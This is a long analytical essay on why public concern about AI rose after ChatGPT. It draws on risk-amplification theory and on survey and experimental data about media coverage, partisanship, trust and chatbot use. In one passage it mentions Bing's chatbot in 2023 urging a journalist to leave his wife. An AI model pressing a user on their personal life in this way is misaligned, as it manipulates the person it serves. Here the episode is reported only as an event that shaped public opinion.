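*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) presents the best-known theory of this process. The theory was meant to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to events that experts consider minor. For example, in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released radioactivity that experts thought unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, and reactors worldwide ran less.

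The process starts with a signal, an event or statement from which people learn something about a risk. Most people hear about it secondhand from scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners, opinion leaders and friends, whom Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations. Each station passes on only part of the message, and may strengthen it, weaken it or add to it. For example, a careful paper on chatbot errors might become a press release, then a headline, then a remark at dinner, losing caveats each time.

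Four features of information about a risk can raise alarm. Repeated stories keep attention on the risk, even if they are balanced. When experts disagree in public, people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Dramatic reports are easier to remember. Some subjects also bring frightening images to mind, as nuclear power does with mushroom clouds. AI coverage in the spring of 2023 had all four features. Researchers were arguing in public about extinction, and audiences had grown up with films about murderous machines.

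People then interpret what they have heard using rules of thumb and their own values, and they take cues from the groups they belong to, especially once a risk becomes a campaign issue. They may attach a lasting stigma to a place or a product. They also consider what an event suggests about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause less alarm than a small reactor accident, because people understand trains and take the reactor accident as a sign of worse to come. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Nobody was hurt, but readers could conclude that Microsoft did not control its product.

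The public's reaction has consequences that become news and can start another round of reaction. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a cheese that Switzerland recalled because of bacteria. French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

The process can also reduce fear. Smoking and radon gas in homes, for example, worry people less than experts think they should. Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea that there is a true risk which society distorts, and argue that the public often notices harms that technical calculations leave out. Someone could therefore accept that the news spread the worry about AI and still think the worry justified.

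The theory's main weakness is that it fits almost any outcome, because the same newspaper or friend can raise fear or calm it. Kasperson and colleagues call it a fledgling framework and leave open whether it will ever predict reactions. An early test, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, examined 128 hazard events and found that social processes did a lot to shape the economic and social effects, but that amplification depended systematically on the characteristics of the risk. If that holds for AI, journalists could not have produced the same alarm about just any new technology.

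### How the coverage changed

News coverage of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They found 273 headlines about AI in the six months before the release and 1,409 in the six months after. The count rose every month, from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023.

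Positive sentiment in the headlines also fell by 26%, and negative sentiment rose by 59%. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, but there were five times as many headlines in total, so readers would have seen about five times as many negative ones even if the tone had stayed the same.

Sanguinetti and Palomo don't fully trust these sentiment scores, which software produced. Even a person might be unsure whether a headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women is good or bad news. So they built an "AI anxiety index" from nine features of a headline, such as whether it presents AI as the actor, uses human verbs for it, is phrased as a question or speculates about the future. A headline like "Will AI outsmart us?" would score higher than one about a local hospital buying software to read scans.

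The index rose by 11% overall after ChatGPT's release, but it rose by 61% in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones. The regional figure probably exaggerates the change at individual papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo give separate figures for four of the five, and their increases ranged from 16% to 59%. The index for a group can rise by more than it does at the individual papers if each paper's share of the coverage changes, as it did here. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the least anxious headlines of all ten papers, had covered AI heavily before the release, while the *Münchner Merkur*, the *Manchester Evening News* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published little about it before the release and then increased their coverage more than tenfold.

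The index measures how editors wrote headlines, not how readers felt. The main change for readers of the national papers was that they saw far more news about AI, under headlines that were slightly less anxious on this measure than before. If the coverage frightened them, the amount of it probably mattered more than its style.

British coverage was also mixed. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins analysed 671 headlines from January to May 2023 and found them at times paradoxical, with hopes that AI would solve social problems alongside warnings of danger.

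In Switzerland, where acceptance of AI in decisions fell between early 2022 and summer 2023, the share of news articles mentioning AI tripled. Baumann and colleagues took this figure from Factiva, a news database that covers 187 Swiss outlets. They searched only for the full phrase "artificial intelligence" in German, French and Italian, so articles that used an abbreviation or mentioned only ChatGPT may be missing. Members of the Swiss parliament also raised AI much more often.

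Both trends fit the explanation, but two surveys and a rising number of news articles can't show that one trend caused the other. Acceptance of AI in medical diagnosis fell more among French speakers than among German speakers. It would help to know whether French-language newspapers ran more stories, or more negative ones, but Baumann and colleagues published only a single line for the number of articles in all three languages combined.

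*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies from before ChatGPT which suggest that the content of coverage matters. Over three decades, the *New York Times* had covered AI more positively than negatively. In China, a 2019 study found that people who followed the media more saw more advantages in AI but not more risks, perhaps because the government controls the media and presents AI favourably. That would help explain why 87% of Chinese respondents told Edelman they trust AI. But people who already like a technology may also choose to read more about it.

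### What Pew's awareness figures show

The simplest version of the news explanation, that people began to worry when they first heard about AI, can account for at most half of the rise in concern in Pew's surveys. The share of Americans who had heard at least a little about AI rose from 83% in December 2022 to 90% in August 2023, while the share more concerned than excited rose by 14 points. Even if all of the newly aware people, seven in every 100 adults, had been unconcerned before and then became concerned, they would account for only seven of the 14 points. The other seven would have come from people who already knew about AI.

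This calculation assumes that nobody who had heard of AI in December said in August that they hadn't. If some people did, more than seven in every 100 must have been newly aware. Pew also rounds its percentages, so the true upper limit could be between about 40% and 60% of the rise.

In another respect the limit is too high, because many people who had heard nothing about AI were already concerned about it. Pew Research Center reports concern separately for people who had heard a lot and people who had heard a little, and the figure for those who had heard nothing can be found by subtraction.

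| Had heard about AI | Share of adults, December 2022 | Share of adults, August 2023 | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 57% | 56% | 39% | 58% |
| Nothing | 17% | about 10% | about 45% | about 40% |

The last row is rough, since rounding could shift its levels of concern by several points in December and by more in August. Still, if about 45% of the people who had heard nothing were already concerned, only about 55% of the newly aware could have become concerned. That reduces the most they could have contributed from seven points to about four.

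The spread of awareness may even have held concern down, because people who had heard a lot about AI were the least concerned in December, and that group grew. If each group had kept its December level of concern, the change in group sizes would have lowered the national figure by a point, to about 37% in August. The whole rise therefore came from higher concern among people who reported the same amount of knowledge.

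Among those who had heard a lot about AI, concern rose by 16 points to 47%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 23% to 15%. New members explain only part of this. About a fifth of the group had joined since December. Even if 58% of them were concerned, the same share as among Americans who had heard only a little, and the rest had not changed their minds, the group's figure would have reached only 37%.

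These figures rule out the simplest version of the news explanation, but coverage could have changed the minds of people who already knew about AI. Someone who had heard a little about AI recommending films in 2022 and a little about AI causing human extinction in 2023 would have told Pew both times that they had heard a little about AI.

Later surveys make it harder to argue that worry depends on the amount of news. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) reports that nearly half of Americans had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI by August 2025, up from just over a third a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, Pew's measure of concern barely moved, and the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was falling. That fall also counts against the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark, cited by Kasperson and colleagues,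 that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

### Whether AI leaders frightened the public

Some people in the industry blame their own colleagues for public distrust of AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI and invests in AI start-ups, wrote the open letter *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*. In it, he tells other AI developers to take the polls by Edelman and Pew seriously. He argues that hype about AI's dangers has damaged trust in the field, and that much of it came from leading companies that tried to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons.

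This argument is most convincing for the fear of extinction, because nobody can have learned that fear from using a chatbot. It had to come from another source, such as a scientist, a company or a film. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Edelman found some support for Ng's view in October 2025, when 38% of Americans said that fewer "nightmare scenarios" in the media would make them more enthusiastic about AI. But a suggestion like that is easy to agree with, and people are often poor judges of what would change their minds. Edelman also asked what might change people's views of AI, not what had made them worried.

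Brauner and colleagues' survey also suggests that removing frightening stories would have only a limited effect on opinion of AI. They asked 1,100 Germans to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. How favourably people rated a statement was linked more strongly to its perceived benefits (coefficient 0.71) than to its perceived risks (−0.50), and was not significantly linked to how likely they thought it was. The analysis compares scenarios, not people before and after reading the news, but it suggests that AI's reputation depends at least as much on the benefits people see in it as on the risks.

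The usual reply to Ng is that people's worries are concrete. Large majorities of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities. In August 2023, 53% told Pew that AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, while only 10% thought the opposite. Roser concludes that the industry must take such concerns much more seriously if it wants the public's trust. The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, a column from a conservative American outlet, argues that people distrust AI because they see data centres using huge amounts of energy, an internet full of synthetic rubbish, and executives admitting they don't fully control their tools. The column grants that AI may bring real gains but objects to the risk those executives are taking, whereas Ng wants them to stop frightening people.

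However, a worry can be concrete without coming from experience. Most workers who fear for their jobs still have them, and industry leaders such as Dario Amodei have told them to expect job losses. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, though few of them can have seen a computer escape human control. So the reply disproves the claim that people fear only science fiction, but it doesn't show that their fears came from their own experience.

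Pew's August 2023 survey suggests that many people's general worry about AI did not come from their views of its specific uses. Asked about eight uses, between 35% and 49% of Americans said they weren't sure whether AI helped or hurt. Opinion leaned positive on several, including making safe cars, looking after one's health and finding products online, where 49% thought AI helped and 15% thought it hurt. Yet 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in general. People who had absorbed a general alarm from the news would answer this way, but so would people who sensibly worry about a powerful technology because they can't tell what it will do.

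### Democrats and Republicans

Party politics could raise worry if people copied their party's leaders, or if they trusted AI less when the other party governed. Worry changed a lot along party lines, which the national figures don't show. The table combines results from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) with the 2026 figures that Roser reports. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

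| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in 2023, but 7 points less likely in 2026. The 2026 survey included about 1,700 people from each party, so the seven-point gap is roughly four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Pew's national figure barely moved because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less worried.

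The obvious explanation for the partisan division over AI is the change of president in January 2025, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. The Washington Times (2026) links the division to an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. Citing the annual Axios Harris Poll, it reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, and that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of them. The last claim may be too strong, because 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

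Party affiliation may affect worry about AI through trust in government. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. People who think nobody competent is in charge of a risky technology have a reason to fear it, even if they pay no attention to what politicians say about AI.

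Democrats and Republicans are further apart on whether AI's risks are very serious. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought so in September 2026. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than three times the gap Pew found. YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel and reports independents separately, so its party groups may contain more committed supporters. It also measured strong worry, on which the parties may differ more than on mild worry.

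Fear of extinction has also grown among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear AI companies' warnings, so if warnings alone had raised the fear, it should have risen among conservatives too. The difference is consistent with Kasperson and colleagues' account, in which people interpret warnings with the help of the groups they belong to.

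But party allegiance can't account for the 2023 jump in concern. Between 2021 and 2023, under the same president, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats, from 31% to 46%, and by the same amount among all adults. Since nearly everybody leans towards one party or the other, concern must have risen by about as much among Republicans.

Even the later division between the parties may not be entirely political. The title of Pew's September 2026 article, as Roser cites it, describes Democrats as more worried than Republicans about AI "and its impact on jobs". Young adults, whose concern has risen most, lean Democratic, so age may explain some of the party gap. Comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age and occupation would help to separate the effects of age and party.

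### Distrust of companies and institutions

People might also distrust AI because they distrust those who make and use it. Someone who thinks companies cheat their customers and governments serve the rich can suspect that AI will be used against them without reading about it in the news. This explanation competes with the one based on news coverage, though distrust could also make people more receptive to alarming news.

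Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports an international survey in which 61% of people felt at least moderately aggrieved by government, business and the rich. The most aggrieved were 22 percentage points less likely to trust AI than the least aggrieved. Among the most aggrieved, 29% were comfortable with companies using AI, compared with 50% of the least aggrieved.

Grievance could explain why some people distrust AI more than others, but it can hardly explain a fast change. Even if grievance caused the whole 22-point gap, about 41 in every 100 people would have to move from low grievance to high to lower average trust by nine points (9 ÷ 22). Nine points is how far belief that AI is safe fell between MITRE's two polls, which were eight months apart. A rise in grievance that large would have been obvious in other surveys.

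Americans' trust in the technology sector has declined much more slowly, from 73% in 2015 to 63% in 2025 according to Edelman, or about a point a year. That decline may have made people more likely to expect the worst of AI, but most of it probably came before ChatGPT, and it has no obvious link to the first half of 2023.

Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that only 21% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly in 2023, when Gallup first asked. That share grew over the next two years, but in 2025 only 3% trusted them a lot, while 41% did not trust them much and 28% did not trust them at all. *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, from the Turkish news site Harici, reports that the share with no trust at all rose to 31% in 2026, its first increase in the series. With about 3,000 people in each sample, the three-point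 rise is a little over two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real but small.

Trust in businesses' use of AI rose as the share of people who thought AI harmful fell, and slipped when that share grew. That fits the view that distrust of companies drives worry, but people who come to think AI harmful would also trust companies less with it. The data on young people fit either account. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses to use AI, the highest share of any age group. Concern about AI has also risen most among adults under 30.

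Attitudes to business in general are a better test, because worry about AI is less likely to have shaped them. The share of Americans who saw businesses as a positive force in people's lives rose from a low of 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, then fell to 61% (Gallup, 2026). Americans therefore became friendlier to business over the same period that their concern about AI rose by 14 points.

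## Does using AI make people less worried?

Most people who worry about AI can now try it, and how their worry changes when they do should help distinguish between the explanations for it. If people worry because AI is unfamiliar or because they have read alarming stories about it, using it should calm them. For example, someone who has read that AI could end humanity may feel better after an evening of asking a chatbot for recipes.

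The other explanations give less reason to expect that using AI reduces worry. People who resent having AI imposed on them object to losing a choice, and using the software doesn't restore it. A translator who sees a chatbot translate well may become more afraid for her job. Fear of fraud should hardly change, since using a chatbot doesn't stop a scammer from cloning a voice.

### Users think better of AI

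In October 2025 Edelman asked people who use generative AI how it had affected their understanding of complex ideas. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, trust in AI was 36 to 45 percentage points higher among those who thought it had significantly improved their understanding than among those who noticed no real effect. Where the gap was widest, 69% of the first group trusted AI, compared with 24% of the second. Trust was also 26 to 46 points higher among employees who thought AI had helped them find solutions at work than among those who didn't.

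Everyone in these comparisons had used generative AI, so they compare rewarding experiences with unremarkable ones. The answers ran from "significantly improved" to "no real impact", so respondents apparently couldn't say that AI had confused them. Trust may also have come before the experience. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may accept its explanation of a mortgage and feel better informed, while someone who distrusts it may check every line and feel they gained nothing.

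Very bad experiences are uncommon even among people who reject AI, at 18% according to Edelman. But Edelman asked only people who use generative AI at least occasionally, so the figure excludes anyone who had a bad experience and stopped using it entirely.

Edelman also calculated which attitudes best predicted enthusiasm for AI, holding the others constant. The strongest predictor was feeling moderately or very informed about AI, which added about 17% to the likelihood of being enthusiastic, slightly more than trusting AI did. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and such ratings may measure confidence rather than knowledge. In the summer of 2026, Rutgers found that 82% of daily users thought they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%, about the same as they would have scored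 by guessing.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured worry more directly. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 American adults from an opt-in panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.45. Concern was 0.26 points lower among people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT, after allowing for gender, education, income, party, religiosity and views on science and innovation.

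This difference is small, about the same as the one between men and women in the same analysis. Users and non-users differed much more in their views on AI's development and benefits. Users' support for developing AI further was 0.86 points higher, and their belief that its benefits outweigh its risks was 0.65 points higher. The eight outcomes included faked election photographs, scam calls, excessive policing of some neighbourhoods and kindergarten children who prefer robot kittens to people. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter learns that AI is handy, but learns very little about these dangers.

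*Between AI fear and digital agency* reports a similar link in a survey of 1,800 people. Tech-savvy respondents saw less risk in generative AI, while people unfamiliar with it were more afraid of its power over what the public believes.

### More users but no less worry

AI use has grown quickly. Rutgers found that 50% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool in November 2024 and 72% had by the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 49% of Americans used chatbots in February 2026 in Pew's random-sample survey, up from about a third in 2024. The share of Americans who told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

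Worry about AI did not fall as more people used it. Pew Research Center's measure of concern barely moved between 2024 and 2026, and Gallup's rose in 2026. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more people use chatbots than before, but that views of AI and the speed of its progress still lean negative. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll also found that use had increased, and that opinion had worsened.

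The people who use AI most are about as worried about it as everyone else. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of other respondents were worried ((50 − 0.27 × 48) ÷ 0.73). The gap of about three points is less than twice its standard error of 1.6, so there may be no real difference. The gaps in trust that Edelman found were more than ten times as large, which suggests that a good experience makes people more willing to rely on AI without easing their worry about what it will do.

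Worry about AI has eased in some American surveys. Fewer people told Gallup that AI was harmful in 2025 than in 2023, and concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points in Pew's surveys between 2023 and 2026. Middle-aged Americans were also catching up with the young in using AI for personal activities during 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Perhaps some of them tried a chatbot and found it less alarming than they had expected. But NORC found that personal use also rose among people aged 60 and over, from 36% in April 2025 to 50% in November. Their concern didn't ease in the same way, as the share of over-65s who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 56% in 2025 to 59% in 2026.

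Using AI may also make a general worry more personal. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, uses Pew's December 2022 survey to compare employed people who used AI several times a day or more with lighter users, weighted to match them on industry, age, education and other traits. Among the heavy users, those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were about 50 percentage points more likely than others to expect a major impact on themselves, compared with about 40 points among the lighter users.

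Ford concludes that familiarity with AI makes people more aware of the risk to them. However, Pew asked only how large the impact would be, so a heavy user who expected AI to make her job much easier would count the same as one who expected to lose hers. Pew also ran the survey two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so most of this use involved older kinds of AI. The University of South Carolina similarly found in 2025 that professionals in knowledge and creative fields were especially alert to job losses, although people with positive attitudes to AI tended to worry less about its risks to society.

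### How users can be calmer while a country grows more worried

People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so users could be less worried than non-users even if using AI had never reduced anyone's worry. Researchers call this the selection problem.

Suppose a town has 100 people. In the first year 40 use AI, and in the second year 30 more start. Between the two years, an alarming story raises worry by ten percentage points in every group, and using AI has no effect on worry.

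| Invented group | People | Worried in year one | Worried in year two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI in both years | 40 | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) |
| Start using AI in year two | 30 | 15 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| Never use AI | 30 | 21 (70%) | 24 (80%) |
| Whole town | 100 | 48 (48%) | 58 (58%) |

In year one, 30% of users and 60% of non-users are worried. In year two, the figures are 49% and 80%. Overall worry rises by ten points as use grows from 40% to 70%, and nobody becomes calmer by using AI. But a pollster would find users about 30 points less worried than non-users in both years, and could easily conclude that AI reassures people who try it.

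The pollster couldn't prove the opposite either. With a new sample each year, nobody knows how worried the 30 late starters were before they began using AI. If 20 of them had been worried in year one instead of 15, and 16 of the people who never use AI had been worried instead of 21, the pollster's figures for users and non-users would be the same. But the late starters would have become less worried, since only 18 of them were worried a year later.

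Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* reports a lasting gap in trust between people who use ChatGPT and people who don't. In each survey, between 26% and 35% of all respondents agreed that software with AI is trustworthy, and that share has not trended upward since the end of 2023.

Some people also say that distrust keeps them from using AI. Among Americans who use it less than once a month, 43% told Edelman that distrust of the technology was one reason. The share was 37% in Germany and 34% in Britain, but only 5% in China. The Next Web reports that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as the reason.

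Statistical controls for gender, education or politics, like the ones Palm and colleagues used, can remove part of the problem, but they can't account for differences the survey didn't measure, such as how someone felt about AI before trying it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which analyzes Pew data, likewise treats any link between use and attitudes as descriptive, not as evidence of cause.

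### Experiments with chatbots

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the largest trial here. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone did three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers told 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the other 537 not to, then asked everyone about AI.

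The ChatGPT group viewed AI more favorably than the other group, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted the opposite in a plan they registered beforehand. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to agree that people like them would benefit from AI and that its benefits exceed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. The two groups were equally afraid of losing their jobs, although the researchers had expected more fear in the ChatGPT group. Very few people in either group thought they were likely to lose their jobs.

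The trial is good evidence that using a chatbot can improve people's opinion of AI. It is also evidence that watching ChatGPT do office tasks doesn't make office workers afraid for their jobs, at least in the first half hour. The typical participant finished in 28 minutes and answered the questions immediately afterwards, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted a week. It also didn't include people who refuse to open an account, and their worry would have to ease for the national figures to change. Of those who took part, 23% never used the account they had, and Haslberger and colleagues think that complete beginners might have reacted more strongly.

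Even a lasting effect of this size would barely change a national poll. Rutgers found that the share of adults using AI grew by 22 points between late 2024 and 2026. If each new user became 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat and stayed that way, the share of all adults who see a threat would fall by about two points (0.22 × 0.10). By comparison, concern rose 14 points in Pew's 2023 poll. So AI use could have calmed people a little throughout these years while something else made the country more worried.

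Smaller trials suggest that using a chatbot may not ease worry much beyond the chatbot itself. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had never used a chatbot. Some had a short conversation with one built on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and others had none. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more and had a more realistic idea of what it could do. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar settings such as medicine, but not in abstract or speculative ones, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

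This seems to conflict with the British trial, in which people became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. The smaller sample may be the reason, since with about 110 people in each group, Schmidt and colleagues would often have missed an effect as small as the one Haslberger and colleagues found. The British participants also used ChatGPT for several pieces of work, which may have impressed them more than a conversation would.

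*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes a longer trial at a university in Singapore. In 2025, 52 participants chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a night over five nights, and kept a journal for another five. Half did the chatting first. Participants found the chatbot more empathetic and lifelike after the week of chatting, but their general attitudes to AI were no different from those after the week of journaling. A trial of this size can reliably detect only a fairly large effect. The researchers also took no measurements beforehand, and by 2025 university students may have known ChatGPT too well for five more conversations to change their attitudes.

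### Following the same people over time

Panel surveys can last much longer than experiments, and the few that exist suggest that attitudes neither steadily improve nor steadily worsen with use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people surveyed three times over more than a year. By the last survey they felt more dependent on AI, but both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it had weakened since the second survey. People may simply have stopped having strong feelings about a tool they had got used to. However, the study had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of other events during that period.

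Use may also make people more wary of particular risks. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of how people solve problems with AI, participants' average rating of their data's safety fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 4.9, close to the middle of the scale. The decline is consistent with people trusting a chatbot with their information at first and becoming more careful as they share more.

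Panel evidence also counts against the view that news coverage caused the worry. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combines repeated surveys of the same respondents after ChatGPT's launch with an analysis of the news. The public soon knew about ChatGPT, but exposure to news ultimately did not change people's perceptions of its effect on society. The researchers asked about ChatGPT, not AI as a whole, so some respondents could have become more worried about AI without changing their view of ChatGPT.

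A large panel that began before people first used AI and kept asking about their worry would answer the question far better. Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, have been collecting suitable data. Their *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* contains repeated measurements of both use and attitudes, but they don't seem to have published results yet on whether use changed anyone's worry.

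### Young adults

Adults under 30 least fit the view that familiarity with AI makes people less worried. Most of them use chatbots, according to McClain and Park, yet their opinion of AI has worsened more than that of any other age group since 2023. The table gives Pew's and Gallup's survey figures for Americans aged 18 to 29.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Pew: more excited than concerned | Gallup: AI does more harm than good |
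| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 47% |

Young adults' concern jumped in 2023 along with everyone else's and eased slightly the next year. It then rose by 16 points in two years, while concern among older groups changed little or fell. Gallup's figures also dip in 2024 and then climb. Both increases are far too large to be due to chance. If unfamiliarity had caused young people's fear of AI, their worry should have been highest at the start and faded as they used it more.

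Many young adults must have changed their minds, because turnover in the age group can't account for the rise. Between 2024 and 2026, about a sixth of the group turned 30 and new 18- and 19-year-olds took their place. If 39% of those who remained were still concerned, as in 2024, the total would have reached only 49% even if every newcomer was concerned (0.83 × 39 + 17).

Some of their complaints seem to come from experience. McClain and Park report that adults under 30 are as likely to think chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it. This age group is also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays may find it extremely useful and still notice that she is getting worse at writing. Many older people use AI too, but they learned to write without it.

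The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026, according to Gallup. A good chatbot wouldn't remove this reason to worry, or their growing expectation that AI will cut jobs.

Even so, young people trust AI more than older people do. In Edelman's October 2025 poll, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 23% of those aged 55 and over. In Britain the figures were 59% and 18%. Edelman's youngest group is slightly older than Pew's, and the poll came before the latest rise in concern. But trust and concern can make sense together if young people rely on AI every day and dislike what they think it is doing to them and their prospects.

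The trials can't show whether years of use cause such worries, because even in the longest one people chatted on only five days. First-time users mostly discover what a chatbot can do for them. Any harm to their skills would take much longer to appear, and they might blame AI for it only after seeing the same thing happen to their friends.

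## Which explanation fits the timing, the countries and the reasons people give

The four explanations for the rise in worry about AI are imposition, job loss, identity theft and fraud, and news coverage and politics. Each implies when people should have become worried, in which countries, and what reasons they should give pollsters. Surveys can test most of these predictions, though some tests are much stronger than others.

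### When people became worried

If news coverage raised the worry, it should have jumped most in the months after ChatGPT's release, when headlines about AI multiplied. If fear of job loss or identity theft raised it, worry about AI should have risen and fallen with that fear. If people resented having AI imposed on them, worry should have grown most in 2024 and 2025, when companies built AI into search engines, phones and office software.

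The table puts Americans' general worry beside the closest yearly measure for each explanation except imposition. The first and last columns use Pew data, and the others use Gallup data. Pew's 2025 figure for people who had heard a lot about AI comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | Expect AI to reduce US jobs | Worry about identity theft | Have heard a lot about AI |
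| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 15% | – | 72% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – | 73% | 26% |
| 2023 | 52% | 22% | 75% | 72% | 33% |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 75% | – | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 20% | 73% | 69% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 27% | 79% | – | – |

By 2023, general worry, workers' fear for their own jobs and awareness of AI had all risen, while worry about identity theft had not. In 2026, both job measures rose by six or seven points, and Gallup's separate measure of whether AI does more harm than good rose by eight. Pew's two-point rise in general worry could be due to chance. Awareness of AI grew by 14 points between 2023 and 2025 without a matching rise in worry.

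Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. American mortgage rates also rose between December 2022 and August 2023, but they are not a plausible cause of worry about AI. The fraud explanation fits the timing poorly because fear of identity theft stayed level when it should have risen. Fear for one's own job fits better, but so would anything else that grew in early 2023.

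If people's fear for their own jobs drove the 2023 jump in worry about AI, worry should have risen least among retired people. According to McClain and Park, concern rose between 2022 and 2023 by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups. These differences are small enough to be chance, so concern rose by roughly the same amount at all ages. A cause that reached everybody, as news does, fits this pattern better than one that mainly threatened workers, although retired people can worry about their grandchildren's careers. The later rise, by contrast, was concentrated among adults under 30.

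The jump also happened outside the United States. Every year the polling firm Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. In Stanford HAI's chart, 39% agreed in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos didn't survey the same countries every year, which may account for part of the 13-point rise, but the rise is close in size and timing to the one Pew found. American politics and the US job market can't easily explain a jump in so many countries.

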